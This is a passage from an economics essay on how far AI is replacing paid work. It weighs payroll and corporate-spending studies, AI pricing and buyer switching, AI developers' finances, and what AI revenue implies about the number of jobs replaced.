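If AI were already replacing whole jobs on a large scale, employment in the occupations most exposed to it should be falling. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this decline in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026.

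They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

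The gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It appears in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work. Base pay has hardly changed in response, so wages in exposed jobs aren't yet falling towards the price of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. But the gap persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest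 rates peaked. Higher interest rates and remote work also don't easily explain why employment differs between occupations where AI is used to do tasks and those where it is used to help with them.

Even if AI caused all of it, the effect on the wage bill is small, because people in their early twenties earn less than the average worker and employers have saved the pay of people they didn't hire while keeping most of their staff. AI sellers can collect something closer to the pay of Tunguz's "marginal hire" than to a department's payroll.

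Company spending records show the opposite pattern. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched payments to AI vendors made through Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, with the online career profiles of workers at 21,559 American firms. The paper counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and compared adopters with similar firms that adopted later.

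In the two years after adoption, headcount was 10.2% higher at the third of adopters that spent most on AI per employee, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. Headcount grew in engineering, sales, customer service and finance. At the firms that spent less, headcount didn't change detectably.

This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because firms that buy a lot of AI were already larger, more technical and faster-growing. Comparing them with later adopters only reduces this problem, since a firm may buy AI when it decides to expand. The gains were also concentrated in the information sector, which includes software and media companies.

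Both studies could be right. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each, and one adopts AI, takes customers from the other and grows to 110 employees, while the other shrinks to 85. Comparing the two firms would show that the adopter did much better, even though the industry lost five jobs. Kharazian and colleagues also define entry-level workers by seniority, whereas the ADP study covers people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, so a 40-year-old receptionist can be in the first group but not the second.

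### Gaps that close

Amodei objects that the bottleneck argument treats AI like earlier machines. A combine harvester could harvest corn but couldn't keep the farm's accounts, so people displaced from the fields could move to other work. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls AI a general labour substitute and argues that it can do so much mental work that the jobs people would move to are exposed as well. Developers also look for tasks a model fails at and train the next one on them, so the gaps that people fill today may not last. In the notation above, he expects a to approach 100%, at which point σ between the automated and human tasks hardly matters.

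His May remark about the remaining 10% of a job was an argument that AI complements workers, but in June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Both could be true at different times. People gain while AI does 90% of their job and lose once it does the rest, as Restrepo's bookkeepers do when a new model learns their last task.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reads the company's data differently. In a July 2026 essay that Lichtenberg describes, he reported that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He found no occupation in which Claude handles every task. He also saw that people who know a field well succeed with Claude more often and recover better from its mistakes. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but he acknowledged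 that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI had weakened.

McCrory's evidence counts against the claim that AI is already a general substitute, but it is much weaker evidence about the next few years because the employment data lag behind changes in the models. Ramp's data end in February 2026, when no agent had passed more than about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and ADP's data end in June. A model released in November passed 41%.

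The complementarity argument also depends on the speed of change. New demand and new human tasks take time to appear, because customers have to find uses for cheaper work, firms have to reorganise and workers have to retrain. Lichtenberg points out that Amodei relies on this adjustment while also saying that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology. If a claims handler needs two years to become a good negotiator and AI learns to negotiate in one, the handler will finish retraining too late to benefit.

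One kind of data that could separate the two views is how employers' budgets react when a developer cuts the price of an existing model without improving it. The AI bill should rise relative to payroll if AI and people are easy substitutes, and fall if they complement each other. Such cases are valuable because most price cuts come with better models, which mixes the effect of σ with that of a change in the range of tasks AI can do. Ramp already records what firms pay AI vendors, but it would need their payrolls by occupation to make the comparison.

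Pay for the tasks that people keep would also help show who is right. If those tasks are bottlenecks, experienced handlers who do little except talk to claimants should earn more as AI takes over the rest of the job, and employers should compete to hire them. If pay instead rises for a few months and then drops each time a new model comes out, Amodei is closer to the truth.

Researchers could also take the projects that every current model fails, record how many months pass before a model completes each one, and compare that with the time a worker needs to learn a new skill. The Remote Labor Index suits this because its makers score every new model on the same 230 private projects. It would need a companion set of tasks that involve clients, since complementarity depends most on those tasks.

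Measuring how far AI replaces workers requires employment and output figures for whole industries, including the firms that lose customers to AI adopters. If insurers settle the same number of claims with fewer people, AI is replacing workers. If software companies ship five times as much software with the same number of programmers, demand has grown fast enough to keep those programmers employed, and AI sellers are earning money from work that was never part of any payroll.

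## What buyers pay for AI now compared with the workers it replaces

AI sellers' revenue also depends on what employers pay for the work that AI takes over. Freelance work is a good place to look for that price because a firm can replace a freelancer when the contract ends, without a dismissal or severance pay, and tasks such as designing a logo or writing a blog post have a clear end.

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, compared firms' payments on Ramp's platform to freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, with their payments to AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. ChatGPT became available to all the firms in late 2022, but those that had been spending a much larger share of their money on freelancers had more to replace. Stevens ranked firms by that earlier share and compared how spending changed afterwards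 in the top and bottom quarters of firms. This method removes the effect of anything that changed all firms' spending alike, such as inflation, but not of changes that mainly affected heavy users of freelancers, such as the end of the pandemic boom in remote work.

Freelance marketplaces' share of the firms' total spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI developers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. *AI's first substitution*, Ramp's own summary, reports that more than half of the businesses using freelancers in 2022 have stopped entirely. The 25% of firms that had relied most on freelancers raised AI's share of their spending by 0.8 percentage points more than the 25% that had relied on them least.

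Among the most exposed firms, each one-dollar drop in spending on freelancers came with about three cents more spending on AI. Among firms with middling exposure, the figure was 30 cents. Ramp thinks the true figure is somewhere in between, and Amodei's 20% falls within that range. If AI did a quarter of the world's paid work, sellers would collect $450 billion a year at three cents on the dollar and $4.5 trillion at 30 cents.

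Replacing freelancers explains very little of what these firms spend on AI. The share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell by 0.52 percentage points. At 30 cents of AI spending for each dollar cut, that accounts for 0.16 points of AI spending. AI's share rose by 2.85 points, so at least about 95% of the increase went to uses other than replacing freelancers.

### Why three cents is not a price

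Payment records can't show whether AI did the same work as the freelancers. A firm that drops its illustrator and uses ChatGPT may get simpler pictures, fewer pictures, or none. It may also have given the job to an employee who does most of it by hand.

Subscriptions push the figure down too, because a firm that already pays for 50 seats can give a freelancer's work to AI without its AI bill changing. The records also leave out AI built into other products, such as design software with an image generator, because the firm pays the software company and not the AI developer.

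The largest omission is probably staff time. Suppose a freelancer charged $1,000 a month for blog posts and the firm now spends $30 more on AI. If a marketing employee who costs $50 an hour spends six hours writing instructions and correcting drafts, the posts cost $330, and the firm saves 67% rather than the 97% it would save if it counted only the AI bill. The AI developer still receives only $30, or 3% of the freelancer's fee, so the low figure is a better guide to how much payroll AI sellers can collect than it seems. With $300 of staff time, the firm could have paid up to $700 for the AI without spending more than it did on the freelancer.

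These numbers are far from the 75% to 100% of a salary that Tunguz gives as the price of agents. Both could be accurate, because Tunguz describes employers who can't find staff, while Upwork has plenty of writers and designers, and several AI companies sell a usable substitute for them.

### The price of a finished task

Cost per result gives a truer comparison. On the Remote Labor Index, an acceptable result costs at most $950 with Claude Fable 5, about 150% of the average freelancer's fee, and at most $360 with Fable 5.2, about 57% of the fee.

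Customer support is the easiest job to price this way, since companies already count conversations and know what their support staff cost. Even here, a simple comparison is misleading. If a worker costs $60,000 a year and resolves 10,000 conversations, each one costs $6. An AI seller that charges $1 per resolved conversation then seems to charge 17% of the human cost.

But AI takes the easy conversations first. If it resolves 6,000 that would have taken a worker less time than average and cost $4 each, it replaces $24,000 of work for $6,000, or 25% of the cost. The remaining 4,000 are harder and cost $9 each. If 1,000 of the customers the AI counted as satisfied come back annoyed, and a person spends as long on each of them as on a hard case, that costs another $9,000. The employer's saving in staff time then falls to $15,000, and the AI's price is 40% of that saving.

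| What the employer compares with the $1 price | Price ratio |
|---|---|
| The average conversation, at $6 | 17% |
| The easy conversations AI resolves, at $4 | 25% |
| The same, after 1,000 customers come back | 40% |

The numbers in this example are invented, but they illustrate a real pattern. Sellers' price lists make AI look cheaper relative to people than it turns out to be, and the contract's definition of a "resolved" conversation can matter as much as the price. The seller's revenue is also small next to the payroll. Its AI handles 60% of the conversations, but the seller collects $6,000 from a job that used to cost $60,000.

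### When the AI bill is larger than the payroll

Some companies already spend more on AI than on the people who use it. Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already 'far beyond* points out that the remark doesn't make clear whether he meant the total computing bill or the cost of having AI do an average worker's job. He probably meant the total, because his team does AI research and computing is its main equipment. An observatory can likewise cost more than its astronomers without replacing any of them.

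According to ERE, a website for recruiters, Uber used up its entire 2026 budget for AI coding in four months and capped employees' spending in April. ERE also reports that Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, spends more on AI than on salaries.

A firm can spend more on AI than it spent on workers even if AI costs less per task, because it may buy many more tasks when each one is cheap. Suppose an engineer takes half an hour to review a change to a program, which costs $50, and the firm reviews 1,000 changes a year for $50,000. AI reviews a change for $2. If AI also writes so much code that there are 50,000 changes to review, the firm pays $100,000 a year, twice as much as before, even though each review costs 4% as much. Uber's cap shows that managers didn't think the extra work was worth an unlimited bill, but it doesn't show that Uber paid more per task than an engineer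 would have cost.

ERE also reports Ramp's figures for the heaviest users. The top 1% of companies spend roughly $7,500 per employee per month on AI, up from under $600 in mid-2023, and a software engineer costs about $16,000 a month. ERE reads this as AI at less than half the price of an engineer. But the $7,500 is for AI that works alongside an employee whom the company still pays, so the price ratio depends on how much extra work it produces. If all the employees were engineers, it would look like this:

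| Each engineer's output with AI | Extra work, in engineers | AI's price relative to an engineer doing that extra work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as much | 0.25 | 188% |
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | 94% |
| 2 times | 1 | 47% |
| 5 times | 4 | 12% |

These companies may be paying close to full human price or about an eighth of it, and their spending alone can't settle which.

Most firms spend far less than this. The median company in Ramp's data spends about $11 per employee. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of American executives, conducted with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Their firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026. More than half expected to spend $200 or less per employee, while the top tenth planned at least $2,800. Firms in professional and business services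 planned an average of $3,470, and manufacturers nearly $900. Planned spending totals about $280 billion, or 1.7% of what American employers pay their employees. This includes hardware, training and IT staff, so AI companies receive only part of it.

In an earlier survey by the same researchers, executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 2.25% over three years. For a worker who costs $100,000, that is worth about $2,250 a year. Spending of $2,068 would then be about 92% of the value of the labour it saves, much closer to parity than the freelance figures. I would not rely on this ratio, because some of the 2026 spending is a one-off cost of getting started, and the firms that spend the most may expect much more than 2.25%. But it suggests that the average American firm isn't yet getting AI work for 3% of the cost of the labour it replaces.

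### How readily buyers switch

A seller can keep its price above its costs only if customers keep buying at that price. The most detailed evidence on whether AI customers do comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). It uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection and switch between them easily.

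Demirer and colleagues' cleanest test compares companies that host the same open-weight model on the same day. A 10% lower price was associated with only about 11% more use. If hosts competed only on price, as in Bertrand competition, one that cut its price slightly should win almost all the customers. Some hosts charged several times as much as others for the same model.

A seller whose customers always reacted this weakly to price would earn the most by charging about ten times its cost (for an elasticity of 1.11, the most profitable price is cost × 1.11 / 0.11). Hosts of cheap open models surely don't earn margins that high, so the estimate must describe how buyers react within days, not over a year. Part of the reaction also comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses the host for customers who don't pick one.

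*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, compares different models and finds that use responds even less to price, with models priced 10% lower getting 0.5% to 0.7% more use. It concludes that developers of closed models, which only they and their partners can run, have pricing power for important work. But better models cost more, so simply comparing price and use misses much of customers' response to price. Demirer and colleagues' own estimate of that response was about half as large when they didn't account for differences between models.

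The price gaps that buyers tolerate are better evidence. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet closed models handled most of OpenRouter's traffic through 2025. A later version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, again finds a gap of about 90%. Developers of closed models also seldom change their prices. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open ones.

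On Azure, more than half of firms used only one model in any given month, and most of those that used several gave more than 90% of their work to one. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers moved to it from Claude 3.5 almost one for one, and use of other companies' models hardly changed.

Customers do switch to better models, though. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and the ten most popular models that December had not existed in February. Buyers therefore seem to care much more about quality than price, which gives the developer of the best model pricing power for the few months its lead lasts.

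These prices do not follow wages. Users paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens of input for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Lawyers earn far more than search engine optimisers, so if wages set the price, legal work would have the higher price. A legal task may use more tokens, and OpenRouter's legal customers may ask mostly simple questions, but these differences are unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

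The balance between open and closed models shifted in 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025 and cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23% of tokens, although their total use had grown.

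Cheap models took over most of the volume, as the competitive argument predicts, but expensive models kept most of the revenue. At the 2025 prices, their 80% of the tokens would have brought in about 97% of the spending. In July 2026, their 23% of the tokens would still have brought in about 70%, if all the remaining traffic went to models at the open price.

OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) calls them the segment most sensitive to price and capability, and notes that large companies with negotiated contracts are missing from the data. A bank that has spent six months testing one model in its loan department will switch more slowly. Developers probably have more pricing power with large companies than OpenRouter's figures suggest, though these companies are also big enough to negotiate discounts.

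### Whether today's prices cover the cost

Today's prices would be a poor guide to later ones if sellers were losing money on them. According to ERE's account of leaked financial statements, OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and had operating costs of $34 billion. With the same customers and usage, it would have had to charge 2.6 times as much to cover those costs. ERE expects AI companies to raise prices once customers depend on them, as Uber did.

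Part of the $34 billion paid for running models for paying customers, which is the cost of supply, c. The rest paid for research, training, sales, and running ChatGPT for free users. A developer can charge several times c and still make a large loss while it trains the next model, as in the example Amodei gave Patel. OpenAI's prices in 2025 were below its full cost, but we can't tell from the totals whether they were below c.

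Anthropic's position is very different. It earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion on about $33 billion of revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. Prices about 4% higher would have covered all its costs, including research and training.

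OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations last quarter, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its revenue is about $12.5 billion a quarter, so to break even it would have to roughly double its prices without losing customers.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. The report partly blames the poor reception of its latest model. Forlini adds that OpenAI's revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter, and that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at this year's forecast rate of spending. OpenAI can therefore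 afford to keep its prices low for some time, and while it does, competitors will find it hard to raise theirs.

If all AI prices rose 2.6-fold, the three cents in Stevens's study would become eight cents and the thirty cents would become 78. AI would still be very cheap compared with a freelancer at the low end, but at the high end most of the saving would disappear and many firms would probably go back to hiring people.

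### AI revenue against payroll

When scoring AI forecasts in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July. That is 0.17% of a $60 trillion world payroll. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the total at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

Anthropic has since told regulators that its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). With OpenAI's $50 billion, the total is $131 billion, or 0.22% of payroll.

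OpenAI's revenue figure leaves out some of what customers pay through cloud companies, while Anthropic's includes it. Counted Anthropic's way, OpenAI's revenue would be about $70 billion (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Payroll measures what employers spend, so it should be compared with everything buyers pay for AI. On that basis the total is about $151 billion, or 0.25% of payroll.

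Annualised revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so it overstates what a growing company earned over the past year. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimates in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, a podcast interview, that buyers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. His total also includes sales by other companies, such as the coding company Cursor, and equals 0.18% of payroll.

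Growth has slowed. The two companies' combined total rose by about a quarter in the three months or so after You and Bye's count, a pace of 2.4-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. At 2.4-fold a year, they would still reach Amodei's $3 trillion in about three and a half years, although no company of that size has ever kept up such a pace.

If all AI revenue went to replacing workers, AI's share of the world's paid work would equal its revenue as a share of payroll, divided by the ratio of its price to the human price for the same work. With revenue of $151 billion and a price of three cents for work that would earn a person a dollar, AI would already do more than 8% of the world's paid work, equivalent to 50 million jobs at $100,000 each. At thirty cents it would do 0.8%, or 5 million jobs, and at the full human price 0.25%, or 1.5 million.

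The first of those is hard to believe, because the ADP payroll records show no widespread job losses. Either buyers usually pay much more than three cents for each dollar of labour that AI replaces, or most of what they buy doesn't replace anybody. Consumers' subscriptions certainly don't replace anybody, and Ramp's firms spent about 95% of their AI money on something other than replacing freelancers.

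### Twenty-five million jobs or 250 million

Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, estimates that AI sellers need $2.5 trillion a year in revenue to justify today's spending on AI, about 17 times the current $151 billion. If AI replaces workers who cost $100,000 a year each and sellers keep the whole saving, they need to replace 25 million workers. If they keep a tenth, they earn $10,000 a year per job and need to replace 250 million, more than all the jobs in the United States.

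| AI's price relative to the worker | Revenue per $100,000 job | Jobs needed for $2.5 trillion | Wages those jobs used to pay | Share of $60 trillion payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | 25 million | $2.5 trillion | 4% |
| 30% (Ramp, middling exposure) | $30,000 | 83 million | $8.3 trillion | 14% |
| 20% (Amodei) | $20,000 | 125 million | $12.5 trillion | 21% |
| 10% | $10,000 | 250 million | $25 trillion | 42% |
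| 3% (Ramp, most exposed) | $3,000 | 833 million | $83 trillion | 139% |

The world doesn't have 250 million jobs that cost $100,000, since the whole American wage bill is about $17 trillion. Replacing lower-paid workers doesn't help, because sellers earn less from each one. If AI is priced at 10% of the wages it replaces, sellers have to replace $25 trillion of wages, whether those wages belong to 250 million people or a billion. At 3%, replacing every worker on earth wouldn't bring in enough revenue.

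If half of the $2.5 trillion came from advertising, consumer subscriptions and work that nobody paid for before, the number of jobs in each row would halve.
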